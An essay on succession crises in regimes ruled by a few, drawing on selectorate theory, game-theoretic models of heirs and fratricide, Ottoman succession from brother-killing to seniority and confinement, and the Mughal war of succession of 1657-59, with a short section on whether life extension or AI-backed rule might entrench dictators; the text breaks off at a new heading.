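# Succession crises in regimes ruled by a few, and whether AI or longer lives would end them

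## What a succession crisis is and why rule by a few invites one

A succession crisis is a period when people dispute, or expect to dispute, who will rule next, and may settle the matter by force. Democracies mostly avoid such crises by holding elections, but monarchies and dictatorships have found them harder to avoid. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts that in Europe between 1000 and 1800, the death of a monarch could bring civil war, foreign invasion or both.

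A ruler's death would probably threaten even a regime that could defeat every foreign army and rebel force. The empires of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne all broke up over the succession. Alexander's generals fought each other to succeed him, and in the other two empires the rulers' grandsons fought each other.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises the economist Bryan Caplan's view that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended in one of two ways. Either a foreign power defeated them, or a new leader relaxed the system once the old one had gone, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. Caplan attributes the relaxing partly to foreign comparisons. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he argued that a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall behind. On this argument, a state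 without such rivals would avoid much of the danger in succession. The political scientist John Herz, in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock, in 1987, located the danger within the ruler's own circle, and their reasoning does not depend on foreign countries.

### Who keeps a ruler in power

A narrow regime is a government whose ruler needs the support of only a few people to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines two terms that make "a few" more exact. The winning coalition is the set of people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who could join a winning coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, leaving three candidates for the throne, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult had a vote, but the winning coalition was the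 Republican Guard and Saddam's own kinsmen, who kept him in power.

A ruler with a small coalition can reward each member with exclusive privileges, such as business advantages, protection from the law and permission to take bribes. A member who defects to a rival may lose all of them, because the rival can fill a new coalition from a large selectorate and may not need him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this to explain why such supporters are loyal. It also explains why they fear the ruler's death. Their privileges came from him, and the next ruler may give them to somebody else, even though the members never defected.

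*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory, questions how useful these concepts are in authoritarian systems where formal institutions for handing over power are absent or count for little. This matters because many of the worst successions happen in such systems. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) emphasize who belongs to the ruling group and whether its members can restrain the ruler more than how many members there are. The head of a military junta and a lone strongman may depend on equally few people, but only the head of the junta has fellow officers who can restrain him. The strongman's government is a personalist dictatorship, in which one person, rather than a party, army or royal house, controls appointments and policy.

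### A fight, a deposition, the fall of a regime

Talk of "succession crises" can run together three events that also happen separately, and the evidence on each is different.

One kind of succession crisis is a fight among claimants after a ruler's death. King John of England died in 1216 and left the throne to a nine-year-old, Henry III. His regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war against the French crown prince, who was trying to take England. Nobody had deposed John, and Henry kept the crown. A study of 28 European states over 800 years by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that successions after natural deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war (quoted in Opalo 2020, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*).

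Another is deposition, the removal of a ruler against his or her will, including by murder. A ruler can be deposed without much of a contest over who comes next. When extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group went on governing by the same rules. Rulers still have good reason to fear deposition. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of leaders ousted in personalist dictatorships faced exile, prison or death straight afterward, compared with 37% in dictatorships run by a dominant party.

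A regime falls when the basic rules about who can lead and who has a say in policy change. The Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua counts as one regime, although the leader changed. In Iran in 1979, by contrast, the Shah and the monarchy fell together. Between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime. In personalist dictatorships, however, rulers and regimes fall at similar rates. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) adds that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to throw the regime into crisis.

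### A ruler, two generals and a son

An invented case illustrates what Herz and Tullock meant. A ruler aged 60 governs with the help of two generals, a 55-year-old who commands the capital's garrison and a 52-year-old who commands the frontier army. The ruler also has a 25-year-old son. Everyone expects the ruler to live to about 75.

Suppose the ruler names no heir. Both generals live well under him and would rather keep what they have than risk it, because, as Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) argue in *Delivering Stability*, a person who grabs for power may fail, and whoever wins will probably get rid of his competitors. If the generals could agree today on almost any successor, both would be safer. But the garrison general does not know whom the frontier general would accept, and he can hardly ask without looking like a plotter. So he recruits loyal officers in case he needs them. The frontier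 general hears of it and does the same.

When a ruler has named no successor, his supporters have difficulty agreeing on one. This is the coordination problem. Herz had already seen that they will anticipate the struggle and plan for it, and that planning endangers the ruler while he is still alive. A general who expects a fight anyway may prefer to choose when it starts, and if his coup succeeds, he is the obvious person for everyone else to support. Montesquieu had noticed two centuries earlier that contenders who expect prison or death if they lose have even more reason to try for the throne.

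If the ruler now names the frontier general as his heir, the coordination problem eases at once. The garrison general knows whom to back, even if he dislikes the choice, and the privileges the ruler gave him have some chance of surviving the ruler's death. But the heir would take power at 52 if the ruler died tonight, and at 67 if he waited for a natural death. His new title also makes him stronger, since officials who want a future will start doing him favours. Herz called this the crown-prince problem, the danger that a named successor removes the ruler instead of waiting. Elizabeth I of England hesitated to name an heir out of a similar worry. She told the Scottish ambassador that her subjects were never content with whoever ruled them and kept "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed" (quoted by OUPblog).

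So the ruler cannot solve one problem without making the other worse. Tullock's solution was for the ruler to name his son as successor. The son will be 40 when his father is expected to die, with decades of rule ahead of him, so he has little to gain from a coup that might get him killed. "The son is wise to simply wait for his father to die," Tullock wrote. The generals gain too, because they can expect a young heir to reward them for many years. Kokkonen and Sundell have since tested the argument on monarchs across Europe, and Kurrild-Klitgaard (2000) tested it on Danish monarchs in *The Constitutional Economics of Autocratic Succession*. It held up in both studies. The argument depends on fathers being a generation older than their sons and eventually dying.

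### An heir who is afraid

An heir could turn against the ruler for reasons other than greed. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, modelled their relationship as a game of many rounds. In each round the ruler may die, and is more likely to as his health declines. If the ruler lives, the heir gains some power and decides whether to rebel. If the heir stays loyal, the ruler decides whether to strip him of the title.

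Write S for the heir's power, on a scale where 1 means certain success. A rebellion succeeds with probability S. If the heir waits and the ruler dies naturally, he secures the throne with the higher probability S + w (never more than 1), where w stands for the help that law or custom gives a designated heir. Becoming ruler is worth R to him and failing costs him b, so a rebellion now is worth

S × R − (1 − S) × b

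and he compares that with what he expects from waiting. The prospect of dismissal makes waiting worth less.

The relationship between ruler and heir has three phases. At first, the heir is too weak to worry anyone. In the last phase, the ruler is close to death and has no reason to dismiss the heir, since the regime may collapse without one. Trouble comes in the middle phase, when the ruler is still healthy, the heir is already strong, and each fears that the other will move first. An heir who expects to be dismissed may rebel before he is strong enough to expect success. Heirs have reason to fear dismissal. Zhou identifies 27 crown princes in China since 221 BC who lost their titles. The ruler who demoted them, or the next one, executed 21 of them.

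In this model, a fixed rule of inheritance raises w, which makes the heir more willing to wait and the ruler less suspicious. But it also stops the ruler from choosing when to name an heir, and if the heir is already powerful when the rule designates him, a conflict can start immediately.

Konrad and Mui's game-theoretic model in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* (2017) shows that an appointed prince is a powerful threat to the king but can also protect him against other challengers. In the invented case, a frontier general who expects to inherit has good reason to crush a coup by the garrison. Most authoritarian rulers today nevertheless choose not to groom a successor, according to OUPblog, which leaves the coordination problem unsolved. Rush argued in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship will eventually face a succession crisis, and that the expectation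 of it influences the years of stable rule beforehand.

### What two technologies might change

Rush could be certain because every dictator he knew of was going to die. Radical life extension, meaning medicine that stops or greatly slows ageing, would change that, leaving accident and violence as the main causes of death. AI-backed rule, in which AI systems that obey the ruler do the work of soldiers, police and officials, would change how much the ruler needs other people. Neither exists yet in anything like full form. The worry about both is lock-in, where a regime or its aims persist for a very long time with little chance of change.

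The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 80,000 Hours overview *Stable totalitarianism* takes "very long" to mean many millennia, or even perpetuity. Real dictatorships are far shorter. Geddes and colleagues report that dictators last about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes about twice that. Monarchies last much longer, with about 2% of regimes failing in any year. But at a constant 2% a year, a regime has even odds of surviving 34 years and about one chance in 600 million of surviving 1,000. Even odds of surviving 1,000 years would require a yearly chance of failure of about 0.07%, some thirty times lower. A ruler who held power until the age of 150 would be without precedent, but their rule would still be far from permanent.

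One of two rival claims about AI and longer lives is that they would end succession crises. Caplan warned, "Technologically, the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession." A ruler who does not age never has to hand over power, so he never has to name a successor and the generals never have to agree on one. If AI-run machines do the work of the garrison and the frontier army, the ruler does not need the support of generals at all. And if he does want an heir, obedient machines could carry out the handover exactly as instructed.

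The other claim is that the same technologies would make succession crises worse. The son of 25 could wait because his father was going to die. If the father had another 500 years to live, the son might be as dangerous an heir as the general. An unageing ruler could also still die. A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, an online discussion of the idea, notes that violent death, revolution and invasion would still limit a ruler's term. Such a death would come without warning, perhaps to a court unprepared for it. AI-backed rule might also make it easier to seize all the power at once. A usurper in Saddam's Iraq had to win over guardsmen and kinsmen who could each refuse him, whereas a usurper in a regime where obedient machines held all the force would only need to gain command of them.

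## Ottoman succession: the killing of brothers and the turn to seniority and confinement

The ruler in the invented case had to choose between naming an heir he would fear and leaving his generals unsure who would succeed him. For most of their first three centuries, the Ottoman sultans named no heir. They gave their grown sons provinces to govern. When a sultan died, his sons competed for the throne, and the winner killed the others. This is open succession, a system in which several members of a dynasty may claim the throne and the strongest takes it. The Mughal emperors of India also used a version of it.

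After 1603, Ottoman sultans mostly let their brothers live but confined them to the palace. The throne gradually came to pass by seniority, a rule that gives it to the oldest eligible male of the dynasty, often the ruler's brother. The same dynasty therefore tried both fratricide and seniority, and its record shows the drawbacks of each.

### How a prince became sultan

Kunt's *Sultan, Dynasty and State in the Ottoman Empire* (2003) traces open succession to the Eurasian steppe, where any male of the ruling family could succeed. The Ottomans early on limited succession to the dead sultan's sons, which excluded uncles and nephews. Neither age nor their father's choice made any of the sons heir apparent.

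A prince's training began at about 12, when his father sent him to govern a district. He had a household of up to five or six hundred retainers. Soldiers, scholars and ministers who had tied their careers to him pressed him to claim the throne. When his sons grew up, they received districts next to his, and his daughters often married other governors. By about 1510, the five sons of Bayezid II controlled large parts of Anatolia in this way.

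When a sultan died, his ministers hid the death if they could, because household troops without a master might riot and loot, as they did in 1481. The princes raced to the capital. The first to arrive had a great advantage, since he could win over his father's troops and officials before his brothers got there. The others had to fight or flee. Once the winner was secure, he killed his brothers and their sons.

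The legal historian Ekinci, in *Osmanlı Hukukunda Şehzade Katli* ("The Killing of Princes in Ottoman Law"), writes that the princes' districts lay at equal distances from the capital, which would have made the contest for the throne fair. In Kunt's account, however, Bayezid's son Selim governed Trebizond, farther from Istanbul than any of his brothers. Distance could decide the contest, so a father could help the son he preferred by posting him near the capital.

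The troops mattered even when nobody disputed the succession. In 1566 Süleyman I died while besieging Szigetvár in Hungary, and only one of his sons, another Selim, was still alive. The grand vizier nevertheless hid the death for weeks. He went into the imperial tent every day as if to take orders, while an elderly courtier who resembled the sultan wore the sultan's robes and greeted the soldiers from a distance. The army in Hungary was Selim's winning coalition, but he ignored the vizier's request to join it and went to Istanbul, where he sat on the throne without ceremony. He left his father's treasury sealed and borrowed from his sister to pay the palace staff their customary accession money. Kunt dates the real start of his reign to some weeks later, when he met the army near Belgrade.

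### The war of 1402–1413

In 1402 the Central Asian conqueror Timur defeated Bayezid I near Ankara, captured him and broke up his empire. Four of Bayezid's sons spent eleven years fighting over what was left. Ménage's list of rulers in *Ottoman Historical Documents* shows Süleyman holding the European provinces until 1411, and then Musa holding them while Mehmed held Anatolia. Mehmed won in 1413. Kastritsis's *The Ottoman Interregnum (1402-1413)* describes these struggles as bloody and socially divisive. When Timur's son reproached Mehmed for killing his brothers, Mehmed answered that two sultans could not live in one country.

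Defenders of the killings have cited this war ever since, but the practice is older. When Murad I died at the battle of Kosovo in 1389, his commanders and scholars swore allegiance to his son Bayezid. They advised Bayezid to have his brother Yakub killed at once. Ekinci counts Yakub as the first Ottoman prince to die for the sake of order without having rebelled. His death did not prevent the war of 1402, because the claimants were Bayezid's own sons. A sultan who killed his brothers made his own reign safer, but his sons still grew up as potential rivals for the throne.

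### A clause in a code of doubtful date

The most famous text on the practice is a clause in a law code ascribed to Mehmed II, who took Constantinople in 1453. Under this clause, it is fitting for any descendant of his who gains the throne to kill his brothers for *nizam-i alem*, the order of the world, and most legal scholars have approved this. Ekinci points out that "fitting" is weaker than "necessary" or "obligatory", so the clause permitted a new sultan to kill his brothers but did not require it.

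Historians disagree about whether Mehmed II had anything to do with the code. Imber (2020), in *Bağnaz Bir Tevarüs*, the Turkish translation of an essay from 2005, argues that he did not. The oldest surviving manuscript dates from 1620. The rules on how members of the imperial council dine must be later than 1574, and the code gives the chief mufti and the treasurers a standing they reached only in the late sixteenth century. The text also switches between describing what officials do and ordering them to do it. The clause on brothers appears abruptly between rules for military campaigns and a rule about clothing for palace pages. Imber infers that someone compiled the code from several sources, and suggests that this was Koca Hüseyin, a chief secretary who wrote that he had extracted it from the council's records in 1614.

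Ekinci holds that scholars now accept the code as genuine, and that those who called it a forgery wanted to defend Mehmed's good name. Some of them may have had that motive, but it does not explain the anachronisms Imber identified. Halil İnalcık, whose view of Ottoman law Imber attacks, thought the code was disordered because the sultan had inserted points as they occurred to him while going over the draft. That would explain the oddly placed clause, but not the dining rules from the 1570s.

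The anachronisms are stronger evidence for the date of the compilation than for the date of each clause in it. Imber thinks Hüseyin probably passed his work off as Mehmed's knowingly, but allows that he may have believed his materials were genuine. The idea that the killings were lawful certainly existed in Mehmed's lifetime, since Karamani Mehmed Pasha, a vizier and historian who died in 1481, defended them with legal maxims. If Imber is right to date the compilation to 1614, a secretary wrote out the famous permission to kill brothers eleven years after Sultan Ahmed I had declined to use it.

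### The jurists' defence

Jurists could easily justify executing a prince who had raised an army, because rebellion was a capital crime in Islamic law. A prince who had only talked carelessly or corresponded with the wrong people could be guilty of the more loosely defined offence of stirring up disorder, for which the sultan could set the penalty himself. Jurists found it harder to justify killing princes who had done nothing, many of whom were children.

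Most of the jurists who defended these deaths called them a precaution in the public interest. They cited maxims on accepting the lesser of two harms, and the Quran's teaching that *fitna* (strife or sedition) is worse than killing. They also had precedents. The caliph Umar once banished a man from Medina because trouble might later arise on his account, though he told the man he was innocent. Legal handbooks allowed an army to shoot at enemies using Muslim captives as a shield, if holding fire meant losing both the country and the captives. The Syrian scholar Karmi, who died in 1624, compared the killing of princes to a ruling that sacrificed three people to protect thirty.

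These precedents give only weak support for killing princes. Umar banished the man but did not kill him. The captives stood in the way of an attack already under way, whereas the danger from an infant prince was a guess about what he might do in fifteen or twenty years. Some modern scholars object that punishing a person for a crime he may commit breaks a basic principle of Islamic law. Some jurists of the time also had doubts. When Osman II wanted to execute his brother before marching to Khotyn in 1621, the chief mufti refused to issue a ruling allowing it, so Osman got one from a senior judge.

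The thirty people in Karmi's comparison represent people killed in a civil war. His argument holds only if killing princes prevented such wars.

### How many princes died

Ekinci counts 61 princes killed over more than six centuries, 22 of them for revolt or conspiracy. *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire*, an English article on his website, gives a total of 60, with 16 killed for revolt, seven for attempting revolt, and 37 for the common benefit. The totals may differ because a former sultan, killed by his successor in the early nineteenth century, can be counted among the princes or left out. Forty-four of the deaths occurred in the sixteenth century. The accessions of Murad III in 1574 and Mehmed III in 1595 account for 24 of them, and none of those 24 princes had rebelled.

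Popular accounts often give totals higher than Ekinci's 61. No agreed list exists, and the total depends on who is counted. Ekinci's is best read as a count of royal males whom a sultan had put to death, which leaves out everyone else who died in the same struggles. Adding supporters, or princes who fell in battle against each other, would soon bring the total above 61. Kunt writes that after Selim I defeated his brothers, the old imperial cemetery at Bursa was full of the fresh graves of his brothers, his nephews and their supporters. Some killings are also doubtful. Byzantine historians wrote that Mehmed II had a baby brother killed when he took the throne in 1451, but Ekinci rejects this, arguing that Mehmed had no living brother by then.

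### Whether the killings prevented wars

Ekinci argues that the Ottomans chose the lesser evil by killing brothers, whereas in Europe wars of succession lasted for years and ruined whole countries. But the Ottomans kept fighting their own wars of succession for a century and a half after 1413.

When Mehmed II died in 1481, his son Cem proposed to split the empire, with Anatolia for himself and the European provinces for his brother Bayezid II. Bayezid refused and defeated him. Cem fled abroad, and Bayezid paid large sums, first to the Knights Hospitaller at Rhodes and later to the papacy, to keep Cem in custody, because any European power could have used him against Bayezid.

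Thirty years later, Bayezid's sons grew restless as he aged. Selim would have lost a race to the capital from his post at Trebizond, so he did not wait for his father to die. He crossed the Black Sea, gathered support in the Balkans, fought his father's troops twice and dethroned Bayezid in 1512. He then spent two years fighting his brothers. By the end, only Selim and his son Süleyman were left of the dynasty.

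Süleyman in turn grew suspicious of his eldest son, Mustafa, and had him strangled in 1553. Five years later his two remaining sons, Selim and Bayezid, fell out. Bayezid, the younger, feared that their father favoured Selim, so he raised troops and marched against his brother. Süleyman lent Selim part of the imperial army. Bayezid lost and fled to Iran, where the shah took enormous payments from Süleyman and Selim and let Selim's envoys murder Bayezid.

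In each of these wars at least two grown princes had provinces and followers, and each knew that he would probably die if a brother won. Montesquieu's remark about contenders who expect death if they lose fits them. Ekinci argues that princes spared by a sultan always tried to rebel, and gives the example of Korkut, whom Selim I at first made a governor. In 1513 officials wrote to Korkut offering him the throne, he answered favourably, and Selim had him killed. But Korkut had good reason to doubt that his brother's mercy would last, so rebellions by men in his position are weak evidence of what princes would have done if they had expected to live.

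In the peaceful accessions, the new sultan also had no adult brother to fight. Süleyman had no living brothers in 1520. In 1574 and 1595 the new sultan was the only prince old enough to have governed a province, and all his brothers were children in the palace. Kunt attributes this to the ages of fathers and sons and finds no deliberate policy behind it. The sultans of 1574 and 1595 had those children strangled only after taking the throne, so the killings cannot have made these successions peaceful, though they may have prevented trouble later.

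Ekinci has a better case that the killings prevented later trouble. After 1413 no Ottoman prince founded a rival state or a rival branch of the family, and Cem showed how much trouble a defeated prince could cause if he lived. So killing brothers probably helped hold the empire together, but it also gave them a strong reason to go to war in the first place.

### The winner's choice

A sultan deciding whether to kill his brother also had to consider his own safety. In *The Killing Game*, Egorov and Sonin model this choice as a game that continues indefinitely, in which the players know each other's situation. Two contenders fight for a throne, and the winner either executes the loser or spares him. A spared loser contends again in the next round. Executing him gives the winner a quiet round but puts the winner's own life at risk if a later contender beats him.

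A stripped-down version, with simpler algebra than a full game would need, shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance of losing any one fight, and q the chance that a new contender appears after the old one is dead. Let L be the value of staying alive after a defeat, and T the extra value of holding the throne. Killing the loser removes one fight, which saves the winner p × T. But if a new contender appears and wins, the ruler loses his life as well as his throne, and the expected cost of that is q × p × L. Since p is on both sides it cancels, and killing pays when

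T > q × L

Suppose that life after defeat is worth 20 and the throne adds 10. The winner then does better to kill the loser if q, the chance of a new contender, is below one half. Where any ambitious general might try for the throne, q is high and sparing the loser is better. Egorov and Sonin therefore predict more killing in countries with few potential contenders, where q is low.

The Ottoman circle was very small, because soldiers and subjects would accept only a man of the House of Osman. The rebels who dethroned a sultan in 1703 heard a proposal to replace the dynasty with elected rulers, but according to Kunt nobody took it seriously. A sultan who had killed his brothers and nephews had only his own sons left to fear, and while they were young, q was close to zero.

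Egorov and Sonin also predict that executions will be followed by more executions. Ottoman custom made this worse, because a prince who expected his brothers to kill him regardless gained no safety by sparing them. The deterrent to killing, q × p × L, therefore almost vanished.

The model fits the adult rivals best. Most of the princes killed as a precaution had never fought anyone, and the model covers them only as possible future contenders. It also leaves out that a dynasty can run out of men and that a ruler who does not want to kill his rival can lock him up, both of which mattered a great deal in 1603.

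### From killing to confinement

When Mehmed III came to the throne in 1595, he had all nineteen of his brothers strangled. This was the usual method because tradition forbade shedding the dynasty's blood. He buried them with their father. The killings caused widespread public anger. In 1603 he had his son Mahmud killed. Mahmud had been eager for a governorship and had said he would gladly lead an army against the rebels in Anatolia, which his father thought too ambitious. Mehmed died a few months later.

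His successor, Ahmed I, was 13 and had one surviving brother, Mustafa, whom he left alive. *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire* credits Ahmed's tolerant character and the public's memory of 1595, and notes that he had no children yet. The last reason would have been enough, because if Ahmed had killed Mustafa and then died childless, the House of Osman would have ended. The dynasty came just as close to ending in 1640, when Murad IV, who had killed several of his brothers, died without a living son and left his brother Ibrahim as its only male.

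When Ahmed died in 1617, his eldest son, Osman, was about 14, but the throne went to Ahmed's brother Mustafa, the first brother to succeed a sultan in peacetime. Officials said Ahmed's sons were too young, which is hard to believe, since Ahmed had been younger when he became sultan. Many historians suspect that Ahmed's consort Kösem was responsible. Osman was the older half-brother of her sons and might have killed them if he became sultan, whereas Mustafa had no reason to see them as a threat. After three months, the court replaced Mustafa with Osman because of Mustafa's mental illness. Osman complained in a decree that he had lost his rightful turn to a man only a few years older. Nobody had announced a new law of succession, but from then on the throne usually went to the eldest male of the dynasty.

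Confinement came about just as casually. Mehmed III was the last prince to govern a province. Mahmud died before he could get one, Ahmed was too young, and the practice lapsed. Later princes lived in a closed part of the palace, later called the *kafes*, or cage. The killing continued for a time. Osman II and Murad IV both had brothers executed as they were leaving the capital on campaign, when a brother left behind would be most useful to plotters.

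### What the cage did to sultans and princes

By a rough count from Ménage's list of reigns, there was one deposition between about 1300 and 1603, and there were five in the next 84 years. Thirteen sultans ruled in the first period, and only Bayezid II lost the throne for good to his own family or subjects. (Timur captured Bayezid I, and Mehmed II, who first reigned as a boy, gave way to his father in 1446 and got the throne back in 1451.) Six sultans came to the throne between 1603 and 1648, and four of them lost it: Mustafa I in 1618 and again in 1623, Osman II in 1622, Ibrahim in 1648 and Mehmed IV in 1687.

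A living brother in the palace explains much of this. Busbecq, the Austrian ambassador to Süleyman I, had already noticed that soldiers never stopped making demands of a sultan whose brother was alive, and that they shouted "God save your brother" when he refused. The English traveller Henry Blount, who visited the empire in the 1630s, blamed the soldiers' insolence on Ahmed's decision to spare Mustafa. The events of 1622 support both accounts. Osman II had executed one brother the year before, but his uncle Mustafa was still in the palace, and the rebels killed Osman and put Mustafa back on the throne. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, Mustafa was a spared loser who returned, although others did the fighting.

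Other things changed besides the move to seniority. Sultans were giving up command of their armies, and several came to the throne as boys, including Murad IV at 11 and Mehmed IV at six. The Ottoman case alone therefore cannot show how much of the danger came from seniority itself, though Europe's monarchies offer more evidence. *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire* blames shorter reigns on the accession of older and less energetic men, but the boy sultans complicate that explanation. The average reign did fall, from about 22 years before 1603 to 14 between then and 1687, but in the later period depositions cut reigns short far more than old age did.

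The article's other complaints, that princes no longer learned to govern and that power moved to viziers, scholars and soldiers, are easier to accept. Kunt writes that any prince remained a potential sultan, however inexperienced, and that some were "utterly uneducated". Süleyman II had spent 39 years in confinement when he replaced his brother Mehmed IV in 1687. A vizier who had run an army or a treasury had little to fear from such a sultan's judgement. It is harder to say how far confinement damaged princes' minds, because Mustafa's illness may have been one reason Ahmed spared him.

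Confinement ended the wars between brothers. Mehmed IV left his brothers alive throughout his long reign, and none of them raised an army against him, which counts against the old argument that a spared prince would always rebel. The brothers had no provinces or soldiers, and they had less reason to expect execution. Sultans in the empire's last century tried and failed to restore succession from father to son, and the constitution of 1876 wrote seniority into law.

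## Mughal wars of succession and what they did to the empire

While the Ottomans were confining their princes to the palace, the Mughal emperors of India kept sending theirs to govern provinces and command armies. Until 1719, the princes fought for the throne or spent their lives preparing to. Munis Faruqui, a historian at Berkeley, argues that these struggles helped build the empire. Historians used to count them among the things that weakened it.

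### From a clan's inheritance to a contest among sons

Babur, who founded the empire in 1526, came from Central Asia, where any man descended from the conqueror Timur could claim to rule. *Prologue*, the opening chapter of Faruqui's (2012) book on the Mughal princes, describes how Babur's family limited who could make that claim. Babur gave his sons territories of their own, which put them ahead of their cousins. His successor, Humayun, still had to fight a brother-in-law and two half-brothers, and he executed a cousin for treason. Humayun's son Akbar came to the throne in 1556, aged 13. Rebels repeatedly tried to replace him with his half-brother, who ruled in Kabul. When the half-brother died in 1585, Akbar annexed Kabul and stopped giving princes territories.

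After that, only men in the emperor's direct line could succeed, and no rule determined which of them would. The eldest son usually enjoyed the highest honours, but they did not entitle him to the throne. The winner took the whole empire, so a losing brother could no longer hope to keep a territory of his own, such as Kabul.

When Akbar fell seriously ill in 1591, his three sons, aged 18 to 22, began to mobilise their supporters, and he recovered just in time to prevent a civil war. He then sent the sons to separate provinces. He also set up a rival to the eldest, Salim, by giving Salim's seven-year-old son high rank, troops and the use of a province's revenue. Salim rebelled in 1599 and failed, but both his brothers died of drink, and in 1605 he became the emperor Jahangir. Jahangir's favourite son, Khurram, later rebelled against him.

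Losing a war of succession became more dangerous in January 1628, when Khurram, about to take the throne as Shah Jahan, ordered the deaths of five captive princes: a half-brother, two nephews and two cousins. Earlier losers had sometimes been blinded or imprisoned instead. François Bernier, a French traveller who saw the next war, wrote that there was now "no choice between a kingdom and death". Egorov and Sonin's model, in which executions lead to more executions, fits the Mughals after 1628 as well as it fits the Ottomans.

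### An illness starts a war

Shah Jahan had four surviving sons, all by the same wife. *The Prince*, an older account of Aurangzeb's early life, gives their ages in 1657.

| Prince | Age in 1657 | Where he was | What became of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara Shukoh | 42 | The imperial court | Execution in 1659 |
| Shuja | 41 | Bengal, as governor | Disappearance in Burma in the early 1660s |
| Aurangzeb | 38 | The Deccan (south-central India), as governor | Emperor from 1658 to 1707 |
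| Murad | 33 | Gujarat, as governor | Execution in 1661 |

Shah Jahan tried harder than his predecessors to settle the succession in advance. He favoured Dara from the early 1630s and never changed his mind. By 1657 Dara's official rank almost equalled the combined ranks of his three brothers. Shah Jahan also forbade his three adult daughters to marry, which limited the number of royal grandchildren.

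In the hypothetical case of the ruler and his generals, everyone knew whom to back once the ruler named an heir. Shah Jahan's choice of Dara had much less effect, because Dara's brothers had an equal claim under Mughal custom and could expect to die if he took the throne. In the early 1650s, the brothers made a secret alliance against him.

Shah Jahan fell ill in Delhi on 6 September 1657. (Dates for this war follow the Julian calendar, then ten days behind the modern one.) He stopped appearing on the balcony from which Mughal emperors regularly showed themselves to their subjects. According to *Aurangzeb's War of Succession (1656-58)*, a historian's account in Rezavi's Blast from the Past, Dara jailed the agents his brothers kept at court so that they could not send news. The agents would otherwise have reported that the emperor was ill but alive, and their silence encouraged rumours that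 he was dead. Shah Jahan managed to appear on 14 September (the 24th by the modern calendar, according to Scroll.in's *Dara Shukoh*), but he relapsed and stayed out of sight for another month. Dara had a servant who resembled him stand on the balcony, much as the Ottoman vizier had used a double in 1566.

During his illness, Shah Jahan named Dara his successor in front of the nobles and gave him money, troops and more provinces. By 5 December Shah Jahan was well enough to hold court in Agra. At about the same time, Shuja and Murad each proclaimed himself emperor. Aurangzeb was more careful and announced only that he was coming to see his sick father.

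The war began with an illness, but Shah Jahan recovered and lived until 1666. Akbar's recovery had been enough to keep the peace in 1591, and Shah Jahan's probably was not for several reasons. Akbar's sons could see that he was better, while Shah Jahan's sons were far away and depended on letters, which Dara had stopped. They also had the revenue and soldiers of whole provinces. Akbar had separated his sons to prevent a fight at court, but the same policy later gave each of Shah Jahan's sons a base from which to start a war. And once Shuja and Murad had crowned themselves, their father's recovery did little to reduce the danger they faced.

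### Four battles

Dara sent his best troops east against Shuja, under his own son and an experienced Rajput general, Jai Singh. He sent two other armies, under Jaswant Singh and Qasim Khan, to stop Aurangzeb and Murad. Jai Singh routed Shuja in a night attack near Banaras. He then pursued Shuja towards Bihar and evaded orders to return, so Dara's best army missed the rest of the campaign. Rezavi's Blast from the Past treats his failure to return as deliberate, because he sympathised with Aurangzeb.

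Aurangzeb and Murad joined forces and defeated Jaswant Singh and Qasim Khan at Dharmat in April 1658. By convention only a prince should fight a prince, but the emperor's side had not sent one. Dara then placed guns at all the known ferries over the Chambal, the river between his brothers and Agra. The rebel chief Champat Bundela showed Aurangzeb an unguarded crossing about 40 miles away in return for a pardon, which made the guns useless.

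The armies met at Samugarh, near Agra, on 29 May. Shah Jahan had wanted to lead his troops himself, but his brother-in-law Shaista Khan persuaded him that he was not well enough. If he had gone, Aurangzeb's men would have had to attack the emperor rather than another prince. Dara seemed close to victory when he switched from his elephant to a horse, on the advice of a noble who secretly favoured Aurangzeb. His soldiers no longer saw him, assumed he was hurt or dead, and fell into confusion. The mistake lost him the battle, because men fighting to make somebody emperor have little reason to go on once they think he is dead.

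Aurangzeb besieged Agra fort, cut off its water supply and took his father prisoner. Soon afterwards he tricked and imprisoned Murad. Shuja tried again and lost at Khajwa in January 1659. In March Aurangzeb beat Dara for the last time at Deorai, near Ajmer.

### How the nobles chose

Many accounts present the war as a clash of beliefs. Richards (2012), in *The War of Succession*, describes a long political and intellectual conflict that came to centre on two princes, Dara and Aurangzeb, with Dara attracting those still committed to Akbar's eclectic ideas. Dara studied Hindu thought, while Aurangzeb was a devout Muslim who later reimposed a tax on non-Muslims.

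Rezavi's Blast from the Past reports the historian M. Athar Ali's count of nobles with a rank of 1,000 or more, of whom 124 supported Aurangzeb up to Samugarh and 87 supported Dara. Hindus made up about one in six of Aurangzeb's nobles (21) and more than one in four of Dara's (24). Some of that difference probably comes from geography, since Dara could call on whoever was at court and Aurangzeb on whoever was serving in the Deccan. The Afghans, who resented Shah Jahan, were the most lopsided group, with 23 supporting Aurangzeb and one supporting Dara.

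Aurangzeb used religion when it helped. His pact with Murad called Dara the "prince of heretics". Yet between the battles of Dharmat and Samugarh he wrote to the Hindu ruler of Mewar that a king who practised intolerance was a rebel against God. Athar Ali's figures make it hard to believe that most nobles were fighting over doctrine. They had grievances, personal ties and estimates of who would win, and those estimates changed quickly. Nobles and soldiers began to desert Dara for Aurangzeb after Dharmat, because the victory had given each of them a better idea of whom the others would support.

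### The losers, and the old emperor

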